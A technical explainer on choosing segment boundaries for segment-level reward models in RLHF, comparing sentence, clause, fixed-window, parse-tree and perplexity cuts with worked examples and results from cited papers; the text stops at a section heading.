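# Where to cut responses for segment-level reward models in RLHF

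## What a segment boundary is and where it enters RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its responses are better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and its scores are used to train the language model. The reward model usually gives one score to a complete response. A segment-level reward model scores each of several pieces, so a response with one good sentence and one bad one can earn credit for the first and lose it for the second. This requires choosing segment boundaries, the points where one piece ends and the next begins. Researchers have proposed cutting at the ends of sentences, after a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time), at points where the model was unsure what came next, and at changes of meaning or function.

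RLHF is now one of several stages of training that follow a model's initial training on web text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model to answer in a question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward depends on whether an answer, such as the solution to a math problem, is correct. Researchers have studied segments in both kinds of reinforcement learning, which explains some of the confusion over terms.

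### From preference pairs to a trained model

Most later work follows the pipeline that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. They started with a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, trained on human-written summaries. They then showed labelers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, applied the same method to general requests and had labelers rank four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. In both cases, the labelers compared whole responses and did not record which sentence decided their preference.

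To build the reward model, engineers take the SFT model and swap its final layer for one that outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. Training uses the Bradley–Terry loss, which turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the first response. With y⁺ for the preferred response and y⁻ for the rejected one:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ)

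If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Both values depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding ten points to each score doesn't change them.

Then comes the reinforcement learning. The policy, meaning the language model in training, writes responses to fresh prompts and the reward model scores them. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to raise this quantity:

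R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ]

Here π is the policy's probability for the response and π_SFT is the SFT model's. The second term is the KL penalty, and β sets its strength. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer, and to keep its outputs similar to the text the reward model was trained on.

PPO's value function and clipping also matter for segments. PPO trains the value function to predict from the text so far how much reward is still to come. It uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage, which is how much better things went after that token than expected. PPO also divides the new policy's probability for each token by the old policy's and clips this ratio, which limits how far one update can change the policy.

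### One reward at the end, or one for every token

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes its set-up as a "bandit environment", in which the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets one reward, and then the episode ends. But the policy writes the response one token at a time, and PPO treats every token as a separate decision. A reward that arrives only once after hundreds of decisions is called sparse, as opposed to a dense reward, which arrives often along the way. The KL penalty is applied at every token, but it measures drift from the SFT model, not the quality of the response.

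Leaving aside the KL penalty, a single final reward with no discounting gives every token the same reward-to-go (the sum of the rewards from that token to the end). A true statement and an error in the same response therefore start with equal credit. Distinguishing them is the problem of credit assignment, which ordinary PPO handles with a value function. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, notes that researchers still debate how good those value estimates are. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that sparse reward makes the training signal noisier and that the policy then needs more samples to learn.

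This problem is worse for longer responses. Stiennon's summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, while Zhang puts the typical RLHF response at around 500 tokens and hard competition math at 10,000 to 30,000 or more. Zhang also says that giving every token the same credit is crude but works reasonably well for shorter responses. The case for denser rewards is therefore strongest for long responses and fairly weak for a two-line summary.

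Rewarding every token, the obvious remedy, is difficult because tokens often carry little meaning on their own. A tokenizer splits text by the frequency of character strings, not by meaning, and Yin and colleagues list "Brit", "ce" and "redd" among the tokens of Llama 3.1. *MA-RLHF* (Chai, Sun and colleagues, 2024) adds that even whole words can be misleading, since "Big" and "Apple" taken separately do not refer to New York City. The usual reward model adds to the problem because its output at a token depends only on the text up to that token, while the worth of "Brit" depends on what follows. Human annotators would also find it very hard to give token-by-token preferences, according to *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025).

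These arguments are based on the nature of tokens rather than measurements, and they show that assigning credit to individual tokens is difficult but not impossible. Zhang's RED method estimates each token's contribution from the internal states of an ordinary reward model, and Zhang reports that it improves PPO over uniform credit.

### The boundary rule

A segment is a run of consecutive tokens, and scoring by segment falls between giving the whole response one score and giving every token its own. A boundary rule is a function that takes a response of T tokens and returns the positions where segments end, always including the last position, T. Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, write such a rule as a function that marks each position with a 1 (boundary) or a 0 (no boundary). If a rule returns only T, the whole response is one segment, and if it returns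 every position, each token is its own segment.

Take this response to a question about whales, shown first as one unit:

```
[Whales are mammals. They breathe air, nurse their young, and weigh about 2.5 kg at birth.]
```

It makes three true claims and a false one, the weight. A response-level reward model has one number for the lot. Here is the same text as tokens only, in a simplified split (real tokenizers differ in the details):

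```
Wh | ales | are | mammals | . | They | breathe | air | , | nurse | their | young | , |
and | weigh | about | 2 | . | 5 | kg | at | birth | .
```

The text has 23 tokens, and it is hard to say which of them is false. "2", "." and "5" are not wrong by themselves, since "2.5 tonnes" would be roughly right for a blue whale. The error appears only at "kg", after a left-to-right reward model has already scored the digits. Only two of the three dots in the text end a sentence, so a splitter that cuts at every dot will also cut "2.5" in two.

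This short response has 22 gaps between tokens, so there are 2²², or about 4.2 million, ways to divide it. Some boundary rules determine the division from the characters alone. Others need a language model's probabilities for each token, so changing the model can change how the same text is divided.

### Where a cut acts

A cut can enter RLHF at four points, and a method may use it at some and ignore it at the rest.

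The first is the point where engineers read the reward model's score. Lambert explains that a response-level model applies its output layer to the last token's internal state. A segment-level model gives an output for each segment. But the internal state at a cut reflects the prompt and everything written so far, so a score taken there applies to all the text up to that point, rather than to the segment alone. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* therefore uses a difference reward, which is the score of the text up to the segment's end minus the score of the text up to its start. If each token were its own segment, the difference reward for "kg" would be the score of everything through "2.5 kg" minus the score of everything through "2.5".

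An aggregation function then combines the segment scores, because the human labels cover only whole responses and the Bradley–Terry loss needs one number for each response. Yin and colleagues average over segments and warn that other datasets may need a different choice. With an average, the result depends on where the response is cut. For example, two segments scored 1 and −1 average to 0. Splitting the first into two segments that each score 1 raises the average to 1/3 without changing the text.

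A plain sum of difference rewards has the opposite property. Write r₀ for the score of the prompt alone and r₁ to rₙ for the scores at successive cuts:

(r₁ − r₀) + (r₂ − r₁) + … + (rₙ − rₙ₋₁) = rₙ − r₀

The intermediate scores cancel. The prompt's score r₀ is the same for both responses in a pair, so it also drops out of the loss. This leaves an ordinary response-level reward model, and the boundary rule has no effect on its training. The sentence-level paper points this out and avoids the problem by learning a separate weight for each sentence. Judging a boundary rule for a reward model therefore requires knowing the aggregation function used with it.

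The cut also determines which tokens receive a reward during policy training. The sentence-level method puts each sentence's weighted reward on its last token. Yin and colleagues spread a segment's reward evenly over its tokens, so each token in a six-token segment with a reward of 3 gets 0.5. Both placements give the same total, but the reward-to-go within the segment differs. It is 3 at every token when the reward is on the last one, but falls from 3 at the first token to 0.5 at the last when the reward is spread evenly.

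Finally, a cut can define what counts as one action. Chai and colleagues let PPO treat a run of tokens, called a macro action, as one decision. The policy still generates single tokens, but the algorithm multiplies their probabilities, computes one ratio between the new and old policy for the whole run, clips it once and assigns it one advantage. This is ordinary token-level RLHF when each run is one token long, and the whole response becomes a single decision when run length is unlimited. *HISPO* (2026) also groups tokens when it corrects for the difference between the new and old policy, and it treats the whole response as one segment when its rule finds no internal boundary.

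### Three things called a segment

Reward segments are the pieces of a response that a reward model scores. Yin's method and the sentence-level model both score segments but learn from preferences between whole responses. Process reward models, as Lambert describes them, instead need a label for every reasoning step.

Macro actions do not need separate rewards. Chai and colleagues keep a response-level reward model and change only the size of a decision. Yin and colleagues also call each segment an action, but their last step passes per-token rewards to an off-the-shelf PPO program, so in practice the decisions are apparently still tokens.

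Advantage segments are used only to estimate how much each part of a response helped. In *Segment Policy Optimization*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) estimate this without training a reward model. At each cut, they sample several continuations from the policy and measure the fraction that reach the correct answer. A segment's advantage is the change in that fraction from its start to its end. A difference reward is also calculated by subtraction, but it uses predicted human approval instead of the current policy's chance of answering correctly.

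Gong and colleagues keep PPO's value function and leave the whole reward on the final token. Their cuts decide which value predictions enter the advantage A of the token at position t:

Aₜ = δₜ + λₜ · Aₜ₊₁

Here δₜ is the change in predicted value across one token, plus any reward received there. Standard PPO uses the same λ, usually below 1, at every token, so that later changes count for less. Gong's version sets λₜ to 1 inside a segment and lowers it only where the next token starts a new segment. *RREDCoT* (2026) is harder to classify. It gives rewards to the segments of a reasoning trace, but it does so by dividing up a single existing reward.

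| Kind of segment | What the cut decides | Source of the reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward segment | Which tokens share one score | Reward model trained on whole-response preferences, with a score per segment | Yin and colleagues; *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* |
| Macro action | Which tokens count as one decision | Response-level reward model | Chai and colleagues |
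| Advantage segment | Where the algorithm compares estimates of success | Check of the final answer | Guo and colleagues; Gong and colleagues |

A good result for one kind of segment is at best indirect evidence about the others. If an advantage segment works well at 50 tokens, that may be because of the compute needed to sample continuations, and a reward model doesn't sample any.

### What the boundary rules disagree about

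Researchers disagree about whether a segment has to be meaningful. Yin and colleagues want each segment to be semantically complete because they think a complete phrase is easier to score than a fragment. Guo and colleagues state that their partition can be arbitrary. Zhang's secondary account blurs this difference by describing Guo's segments as "semantically meaningful", which Guo's paper says they need not be. Gong and colleagues are somewhere in between, since they hope that improbable tokens mark shifts in the reasoning, but their rule checks only the probability.

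The other dispute is whether the place of a cut matters once segment length is fixed. Gong and colleagues prove that an upper limit on the bias of their advantage estimate gets tighter as segments get longer, but they assume cuts at regular intervals to make the proof tractable. The theorem therefore supports longer segments but doesn't show where to put the boundaries. Guo and colleagues give a reason to care about placement. With short fixed windows, the chance of success may be the same on both sides of a cut, and the segment between two such cuts then carries no signal. A test of placement would need to compare two boundary rules with the same average segment length and different cut positions, whereas replacing sentences with five-token windows changes both length and position.

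## The view that rewards belong to sentences and clauses

Writers already divide their text into sentences, and one view is that a reward model should use those divisions. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*, by Wenjie Qiu, Yi-Chen Li and colleagues, starts from the way people mark essays, reacting to a sentence or a few sentences at a time and then combining those reactions into a grade. This argument rests on everyday experience, not on an experiment.

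Two other arguments are stronger. First, a declarative sentence usually makes a claim, so it can be true or false, while fragments like "ce" and "2" can't. Second, people can judge sentences, so researchers can ask annotators to label them and then check a reward model against the labels.

The argument about truth applies mainly to factual prose. A question like "Have you tried restarting the router?" may be the most useful sentence in an answer, but it is neither true nor false. A line of code isn't a claim either.

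### Marking errors instead of choosing between responses

In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark errors within answers to factual questions. A small language model, T5-large, wrote the answers from Wikipedia passages. Annotators highlighted text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, and text that contradicted the passages or was not supported by them. They also noted missing information.

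The researchers trained one reward model for each of these three kinds of error, and had to decide how much text each model would score at a time. To find out, they gave 300 answers to two annotators each. The annotators seldom highlighted exactly the same words, but they agreed fairly well on whether a given sentence or part of a sentence contained an error. Wu and colleagues chose the units on that basis:

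| Kind of error | Unit that receives the reward | How often two annotators agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% of sub-sentences |
| Wrong or unsupported facts | Sentence | 92% of sentences |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% of answers |

Sub-sentences here are the pieces produced when spaCy, a standard text-processing library, splits the text into sentences and a second rule splits those at commas and semicolons. The unit for missing information is the whole answer, which makes sense because an omission has no location in the text.

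The agreement figures support sentences as a workable unit, with qualifications. The training data held 7,379 sub-sentences with a relevance error and 8,059 without one, so two annotators who guessed would agree about half the time. The 83% agreement is good but far from perfect. Each kind of error has an agreement figure for only one unit, so the figures can't show that facts are easier to judge by the sentence than by the clause. Segments also seem to have a minimum useful size. Wu and colleagues discarded highlighted relevance errors shorter than five words, because these usually carried little information or came from overly strict annotators.

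Their sentence and sub-sentence reward models take the whole answer as input, with a separator before each segment, and classify each segment. A segment earns +1 if the model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. This reward is multiplied by a weight, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for relevance, and placed on the segment's last token. The underlying model is an encoder, which processes text in both directions, so its classification of "2.5" in "2.5 kg" can use the "kg" that follows.

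These rewards add up over the answer, so the boundary rule affects the total reward a policy can receive. An error-free sentence receives 0.3 for relevance if it has no commas and 0.9 if it has two. In practice the relevance reward made answers shorter, because it also penalized every irrelevant clause. When Wu and colleagues removed it, the average answer on their development set grew from about 102 tokens to 179, and the model copied long stretches of the passages.

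The fact model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, and the relevance model 69.6% of sub-sentences. The same group of annotators also chose between pairs of answers, and an ordinary preference reward model trained on their choices picked the preferred answer only 57.2% of the time. The tasks differ, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but 57.2% is close to chance, which suggests that people find whole answers hard to compare when each contains several kinds of error. Marking errors and comparing answers each took about six minutes per question.

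Policies trained on the detailed rewards also did somewhat better. Annotators rated these policies' answers above those of ordinary preference-based RLHF in 30.5% of cases and below them in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. But the two methods differed in the type of label, the number of reward models and the number of rewards per answer, so the comparison can't isolate the benefit of rewarding sentences.

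A separate experiment on toxic language comes closer to doing that. The policy, GPT-2 large, continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and Perspective, a public toxicity classifier, scored the result from 0 to 1. One version of the training gave a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity score. The other gave a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity score before the sentence minus the score after it. This is a difference reward with the sign reversed, and the intermediate scores cancel in the same way, so the sentence rewards add up to the final reward plus a constant. The two versions therefore optimized the same total but differed in when the policy received it.

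Training with sentence rewards made the policy less toxic than training with one final reward. The worst toxicity score among four continuations, averaged over all test prompts, fell from 0.192 before training to 0.130 with one final reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. With sentence rewards, toxicity also fell faster during training, and the text stayed more fluent by a standard measure. Each figure is an average over three runs.

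This is good evidence that earlier rewards can help, but the experiment was narrow. Continuations could have at most 48 tokens, which leaves room for perhaps two or three sentences. The researchers also tuned the two versions separately, using a KL penalty weight of 0.3 for the single reward and 0.1 for the sentence rewards, so the sentence-level policy was freer to move away from its starting point. They reasonably chose these weights to give both versions similar fluency, but the timing of the reward was therefore not quite the only difference. The experiment also compared sentences only with whole responses, so cuts every 15 tokens might have worked equally well.

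### Finding the end of a sentence

Wu and colleagues could rely on spaCy and commas because their answers were short encyclopedic prose. For general use, the first difficulty is to find the sentences. Here is the whale example under three rules:

```
Cut at every full stop:
[Whales are mammals.] [They breathe air, nurse their young, and weigh about 2.]
[5 kg at birth.]

Cut at full stops, commas and colons:
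[Whales are mammals.] [They breathe air,] [nurse their young,]
[and weigh about 2.] [5 kg at birth.]

Trained splitter, if it works correctly:
[Whales are mammals.]
[They breathe air, nurse their young, and weigh about 2.5 kg at birth.]
```

Splitting at every full stop breaks the decimal in "2.5 kg", so the reward model must score "weigh about 2." with no unit and "5 kg at birth." as though the answer had given a different weight. Also splitting at commas usefully separates two true claims from the false one, but the decimal is still broken. This text has no colons, but in other texts a colon rule would split "10:30" in two and separate a list from its introduction.

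Better punctuation tools keep lists of exceptions, so that "Dr." or "e.g." doesn't end a sentence. Someone has to write the exceptions for every language, and some kinds of text defeat the approach altogether:

- In program code, the dot in `scores.mean()` is part of a function call and the commas in `f(a, b, c)` separate arguments. Cutting there produces pieces that mean nothing alone.
- Bullet points often have no final punctuation, so a full-stop rule can treat a ten-item list as one sentence. In a numbered list, the same rule may cut "1." away from its item.
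- Chinese ends sentences with "。" and Hindi with "।". Thai usually has no mark there, only a space, and it uses spaces for other purposes too.

*Segment Any Text* (Frohmann, Sterner and colleagues, 2024) introduces SaT, a splitter that learns where sentences end. The researchers trained a multilingual language model on web text in 85 languages to predict line breaks. Web pages already contain line breaks, so this stage needs no human labels. Most line breaks mark the ends of paragraphs, but earlier work had found that a model trained this way also finds sentences if users lower the probability threshold for marking a boundary.

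SaT's training deletes punctuation marks at random and strips all punctuation and capital letters from 10% of the samples, so that the model doesn't depend on punctuation. SaT also processes up to 48 tokens ahead, so it can use the "5 kg" to decide whether the dot after "2" ends a sentence. It doesn't need the text's language to be specified. The 3-layer version splits 1,000 sentences in about half a second on a consumer graphics card.

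On tidy English, SaT does only slightly better than NLTK, an older tool that relies on punctuation. Frohmann and colleagues report F1, a score out of 100 that falls when a splitter misses real boundaries or invents false ones. The basic 3-layer SaT scored 93.6 on English, NLTK scored 92.2, and PySBD, which follows handwritten rules, scored 69.6. SaT's lead is much larger on messy text. On sentences that mix two languages, with punctuation and capitals removed, a 12-layer SaT averaged 48.2 and spaCy's parser 12.2, though even 48.2 means many wrong cuts. Thai was also difficult, and the 3-layer model scored 68.0 on it.

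Their test corpora include news, subtitles, talks, tweets, legal documents and song lyrics, but no program code or bulleted answers. This matters for RLHF because chat models often write both. A splitter that learned from line breaks might treat each line of code as a segment, which could be sensible, but the F1 scores don't measure how well it handles code.

### Learning sentence rewards from whole-response preferences

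Wu and colleagues paid annotators to label errors. Qiu and colleagues wanted sentence rewards without sentence labels, so they trained on ordinary preferences between complete responses. They rejected punctuation rules for the reasons above, citing decimals and function calls in particular, and used the 3-layer SaT instead. When SaT returned a very long sentence, they split it again at commas and semicolons, so some of their "sentences" are clauses.

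One method splits the response into sentences and inserts a special end marker after each one. The reward model produces its scores at these markers rather than at whichever token ends each sentence. The difference rewards are the differences between scores at successive markers.

Two extra output layers supply the learned weights for combining the sentence rewards. One produces a vector called a query at the end of the complete response, and the other produces a vector called a key at the end of each sentence. With q for the query and kᵢ for the key of sentence i out of n:

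wᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ) / [ exp(q · k₁) + … + exp(q · kₙ) ]

This is the attention formula used inside language models. The weights are positive and add up to 1. A sentence is meant to count for more when the text up to its end is close in meaning to the finished response, but training only rewards weights that help predict preferences.

Suppose the reward model scores the whale prompt at 0, the text through "mammals." at 1.0, and the full answer at 0.2. The sentence rewards are 1.0 and −0.8. With equal weights of 0.5, the intermediate score cancels and the response scores 0.1. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the false second sentence outweighs the true first one, and the response scores 0.3 − 0.56 = −0.26.

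Policy training adds a practical problem, because the policy never writes end markers. After the policy finishes a response, the program runs SaT on it, inserts the markers, computes the rewards and then has to find the tokens that should receive them. Qiu and colleagues use the tokenizer's record of which characters each token covers to look up the token at each sentence end. Tokenizing each sentence separately and taking its last token would be simpler, but tokenizers merge characters, for instance several spaces into one token, so the resulting tokens don't always match those of the original response.

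The update uses Reinforce++, which has the same clipping as PPO. Each token's advantage is its reward-to-go, computed from the weighted sentence rewards minus the KL penalty. In the whale example, tokens in the second sentence get an advantage of −0.56 before the penalty. Tokens in the first sentence get −0.26, because their reward-to-go also includes the second sentence's negative reward.

### What the sentence-level model achieved

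Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model on UltraFeedback, a collection of 64,000 prompts with two responses each. They describe the labels as human preferences, but the full title of the UltraFeedback paper includes the phrase "scaled AI feedback". If an AI system supplied the preferences, the results are weak evidence about whether people judge text sentence by sentence.

On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with a better and a worse response to each, the model's average accuracy was 2.7 points above that of a response-level model trained on the same data with the same settings. The gain was largest on reasoning questions, where the model beat both the response-level and the token-level model by more than 4 points.

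Qiu and colleagues attribute the improvement to sentence-level modeling, since the data and settings were identical. But only the sentence-level model had learned weights, and in their ablation, without difference rewards and learned weights, it did worse than the response-level model. Sentence boundaries alone therefore don't explain the gain. A fairer test of the boundary rule would give the same markers and weights to a model that cuts at arbitrary places.

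They then used each reward model to train a policy based on Llama-3.2-3B and compared the policies on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged which answer was better. A length-controlled win rate corrects for such judges' tendency to prefer longer answers.

| Opponent of the sentence-level policy | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
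| Policy trained with response-level rewards | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Policy trained with token-level rewards | 53.4% | 62.8% |

The win over response-level rewards is clear in the raw figures but nearly vanishes after the correction for length. With 805 prompts, a win rate in a typical comparison varies by about 1.8 points by chance, so 51.4% is hard to distinguish from a tie. Against token-level rewards, the raw lead is modest and the corrected lead is large, which suggests that the token-level policy gained some of its wins by writing more. The paper's examples fit this explanation, since the token-level answers are long and repetitive.

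The advantage of sentence-level over token-level rewards may not extend to larger models. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, 8-billion-parameter policies trained on the two kinds of reward performed about equally. The policy trained on token-level rewards beat its SFT model 63.8% of the time, and the one trained on sentence-level rewards did so 63.0% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also ran all their reinforcement learning with one fixed random seed, so we can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

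Their comparison of splitters is the paper's closest test of boundary quality. They repeated the policy training with SaT models of 1, 3 and 9 layers. The 9-layer splitter improved the win rate over the 3-layer one by only 0.06 points and made training take 19.7% longer, so they kept 3 layers. The 1-layer splitter had the lowest raw win rate, which they attribute to its poor segmentation. But it had the highest length-controlled win rate of the three, which we wouldn't expect if more accurate sentence boundaries produced better policies.

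The differences in splitting may have been too small to matter. Frohmann and colleagues found that the basic SaT stops improving beyond 3 layers, which would explain why the 9-layer version added so little. Either way, a small, fast splitter is probably enough in practice. The comparison doesn't show that sentence ends are better places to cut than others, because all three splitters looked for sentence ends.

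Researchers still assign rewards to sentences. *S2T-RLHF* (2026), for example, divides a single response-level reward among the sentences according to their influence on it. Researchers, including Yin and colleagues, also use sentences as a baseline when testing other ways to cut responses.

### When one sentence makes several claims

The second sentence about whales contains two true claims as well as the false one about weight. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, a sentence is wrong if any part of it is wrong, so the true claims lose credit along with the false one. This is the most direct objection to using sentences as segments, because the purpose of dividing the response was to avoid this shared blame.

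Some research on factual accuracy uses a smaller unit. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward computed by breaking a response into atomic claims, each a single checkable statement, and comparing each claim with retrieved evidence. This handles the whale sentence well, but an atomic claim isn't a segment. "Whales nurse their young" never appears in the text as a run of consecutive tokens, because the sentence's subject is "They" and another verb comes between the subject and the rest of the claim. The checker has to rewrite the sentence to get the claim, so a segment-level reward would need a way to trace the claim back to particular tokens. *Only Say What You Know* avoids this problem by assigning the reward to the whole response.

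Another possibility is to mark only the mistake. *HARPO* (2026) trains a reward model to predict which spans of a response are hallucinated. Part of the training signal is how closely the predicted spans match reference spans. A span can be as short as "2.5 kg", and it can start or stop in the middle of a sentence. The weakness is that someone must decide exactly where an error begins and ends, which is what Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed on least. One person could reasonably highlight "2.5 kg" and another "weigh about 2.5 kg at birth".

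Sentence-level rewards can still work when a sentence mixes a true claim with a false one, because a policy learns from many responses. Some responses will state that whales breathe air without adding a false weight, and those sentences will get good rewards. Over time, the true claim gets a mixture of rewards, while the false one gets consistently bad ones. Giving both claims the same reward makes learning slower and noisier, but it doesn't teach the policy that whales can't breathe air. The exception is when the two claims nearly always appear together, because then the rewards don't distinguish between them.

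Cutting at clauses is the simplest way to reduce the shared blame, and it works best when the clauses are independent of one another. If a splitter first finds the sentence and then cuts at its commas, the false claim about weight becomes a segment of its own:

```
[Whales are mammals.] [They breathe air,] [nurse their young,]
[and weigh about 2.5 kg at birth.]
```

Clauses are also a good unit for scoring irrelevance and repetition, since padding often takes up one part of an otherwise useful sentence. They work less well when one clause depends on another. In "If the patient has no allergy to penicillin, amoxicillin is a reasonable choice," the advice is acceptable only because of the condition. A left-to-right reward model can take the condition into account when it scores the advice, but it has to score the condition before the advice appears.

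Commas are also a crude guide to clauses. They occur after "However" and between the colors in "red, white, and blue", where cutting would produce the one-word segments that using sentences was supposed to avoid. A minimum segment length would remove most of these. Qiu and colleagues cut only very long sentences at commas. This rule is more cautious, but it would leave the 18-token whale sentence whole.

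## The view that fixed token windows are enough

A fixed window ends each segment after n tokens, regardless of their content, and the last segment contains whatever tokens remain. This needs no punctuation, parser or second model, and it works the same way on Thai, Python code and bulleted lists. Rules that cut at sentence or clause boundaries have to detect those boundaries, and each rule fails on some kind of text.

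Another advantage of fixed windows is their constant length. A sentence can have three tokens or eighty, so sentence-level rewards cover very unequal amounts of text. With windows, every segment but the last is the same size, and a policy can't get more reward by adding commas, as it could under Wu and colleagues' relevance reward. If the segment rewards are summed, though, the policy can still get more reward by writing longer responses.

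Defenders of fixed windows can also argue, more strongly, that segments help because they leave the learning algorithm with fewer decisions, and that meaning has little to do with it. PPO treats a 35-token summary as 35 decisions. Five-token windows reduce that to seven, so the algorithm propagates the final reward back through fewer steps. If that is the whole explanation, finding good boundaries is wasted effort.

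### The whale answer in windows of five

Here is the whale example with a cut after every fifth token:

```
[Whales are mammals.] [They breathe air, nurse] [their young, and weigh]
[about 2.5 kg] [at birth.]
```

The facts that whales are mammals and that they breathe air each stay within one window. The claim about nursing spans two windows, and the false claim about weight spans three. "2.5 kg" stays together by chance, whereas the full-stop rule split it.

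The luck depends on how many tokens come first. Suppose the answer opens with "Yes," and "whales" still takes two tokens:

```
[Yes, whales are] [mammals. They breathe air] [, nurse their young,]
[and weigh about 2.] [5 kg at birth.]
```

Now the nursing claim is whole, while the claim about mammals and the number are both cut in two. Nothing about whales has changed.

A left-to-right reward model has already read "and weigh about 2." when it reaches "5 kg at birth." in the last window, so it can still lower its score there. Scoring is harder at the end of the previous window, where the text stops in the middle of a number.

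### What MA-RLHF tests

The main evidence for fixed token windows comes from MA-RLHF, which Chai and colleagues first posted in October 2024. The method uses windows to define macro actions but still gives one reward per response, so the results apply to segment-level rewards only by analogy.

The critic, PPO's value function, still makes a prediction at every token. Chai and colleagues average these predictions over each macro action before computing its advantage. Their equations clip one probability ratio per macro action, but the code in their appendix computes and clips a separate ratio for each token, while giving every token in a macro action the same advantage. If the experiments used that code, they tested shared advantages with token-level clipping.

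Most of the analysis uses Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, and TL;DR, the Reddit summarization dataset that Stiennon and colleagues used. Preferred summaries in this dataset average 35 tokens. Chai and colleagues used 20% of the data for the SFT model, 40% for the reward model and 40% for PPO.

With five-token windows, the average reward-model score on TL;DR rose from 0.84 under ordinary PPO to 1.41. The paper reports this as a 68% increase, but the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so a percentage change in the score means little. The difference of 0.57 is more informative. When two summaries' scores differ by that much, the reward model gives a 64% probability that people prefer the higher-scoring one.

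Training with macro actions was also faster. On HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues that Anthropic collected to train models to be helpful and harmless, the 2-billion-parameter policy needed about 3,100 steps to match ordinary PPO after 5,100. For the 7-billion-parameter policy, the figures were 2,600 and 5,400.

### Four ways to end a macro action

Chai and colleagues compared four boundary rules:

- **Fixed windows.** Every macro action has n tokens.
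- **Random windows.** The program takes the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 10, repeats each three times, shuffles the twelve numbers and cuts the response accordingly. These lengths cover 60 tokens, and anything beyond that becomes one final macro action.
- **Parse-tree constituents.** A parser arranges the response into nested phrases. Starting from the whole, the program keeps opening phrases until it reaches one with at most five tokens, which becomes a macro action. (The appendix and code say fewer than five.) Single tokens such as punctuation marks join the preceding macro action.
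- **Perplexity.** A macro action continues as long as each new token keeps its perplexity from rising, and ends just before a token that would raise it. Perplexity here is the average surprise of the tokens, where a token's surprise is −log of the probability that the model gave it.

If four tokens have surprises of 2.0, 1.0, 0.3 and 1.5, the running averages are 2.0, 1.5, 1.1 and 1.2. Under the perplexity rule, the fourth token starts a new macro action because it raises the average.

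The paper's main text and appendix treat the next token differently. The main text restarts the average at each cut, so a fifth token with a surprise of 1.3 lowers the new average from 1.5 to 1.4 and stays in the same macro action. The appendix keeps averaging over the whole response, so the same token raises the average from 1.2 to 1.22 and causes another cut. The code in the appendix also cuts wherever the perplexity rises from one token to the next.

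Parsing is the most troublesome of the four rules in practice. Chai and colleagues needed a separate parser for Python, and they used ordinary PPO whenever the parser and the language model divided a response into different tokens. Because the parsing results include these cases, their comparison may understate how well parsing works. The perplexity rule needs less extra computation, because PPO already computes the SFT model's token probabilities for the KL penalty.

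### The comparison of rules

On TL;DR, all four rules beat ordinary PPO, and the fixed and random windows had the highest reward-model scores. Chai and colleagues also tested some of the rules on HH-RLHF and on APPS, a set of Python programming problems. APPS has no preference data, so the reward there came from compiling the program and running its tests.

| Rule | TL;DR: reward-model score | TL;DR: GPT-4 win rate against PPO | HH-RLHF: reward-model score | HH-RLHF: GPT-4 win rate against PPO | APPS: problems solved at first attempt |
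|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.83 | – | 1.31 | – | 4.92% |
| Fixed windows (5 tokens; 10 on APPS) | 1.40 | 78% | 1.55 | 58% | 5.45% |
| Parse-tree constituents | 1.37 | 78% | 1.64 | 62% | 5.56% |
| Perplexity | 1.27 | 72% | – | – | 5.26% |

At least on TL;DR, moving from ordinary PPO to any kind of macro action improves results much more than changing the rule for where to cut, as the fewer-decisions argument predicts.

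The differences between rules are mostly too small to interpret. GPT-4 and the human annotators compared responses to only 50 prompts per task, so the gap between 78% and 72% is three prompts, and the gap between 58% and 62% is two. On APPS, with 5,000 test problems, the parser's lead over fixed windows is about five or six problems. Chai and colleagues conclude that linguistic information improves macro actions. The dialogue and code results give some support to that conclusion but don't establish it.

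The same small sample limits the comparison with ordinary PPO. On HH-RLHF, human annotators preferred the macro-action policy 52% of the time at 2 billion parameters and 56% at 7 billion, while GPT-4 preferred it 58% and 72% of the time. A single annotator made the human judgments for the smaller model.

### Do arbitrary cuts do harm?

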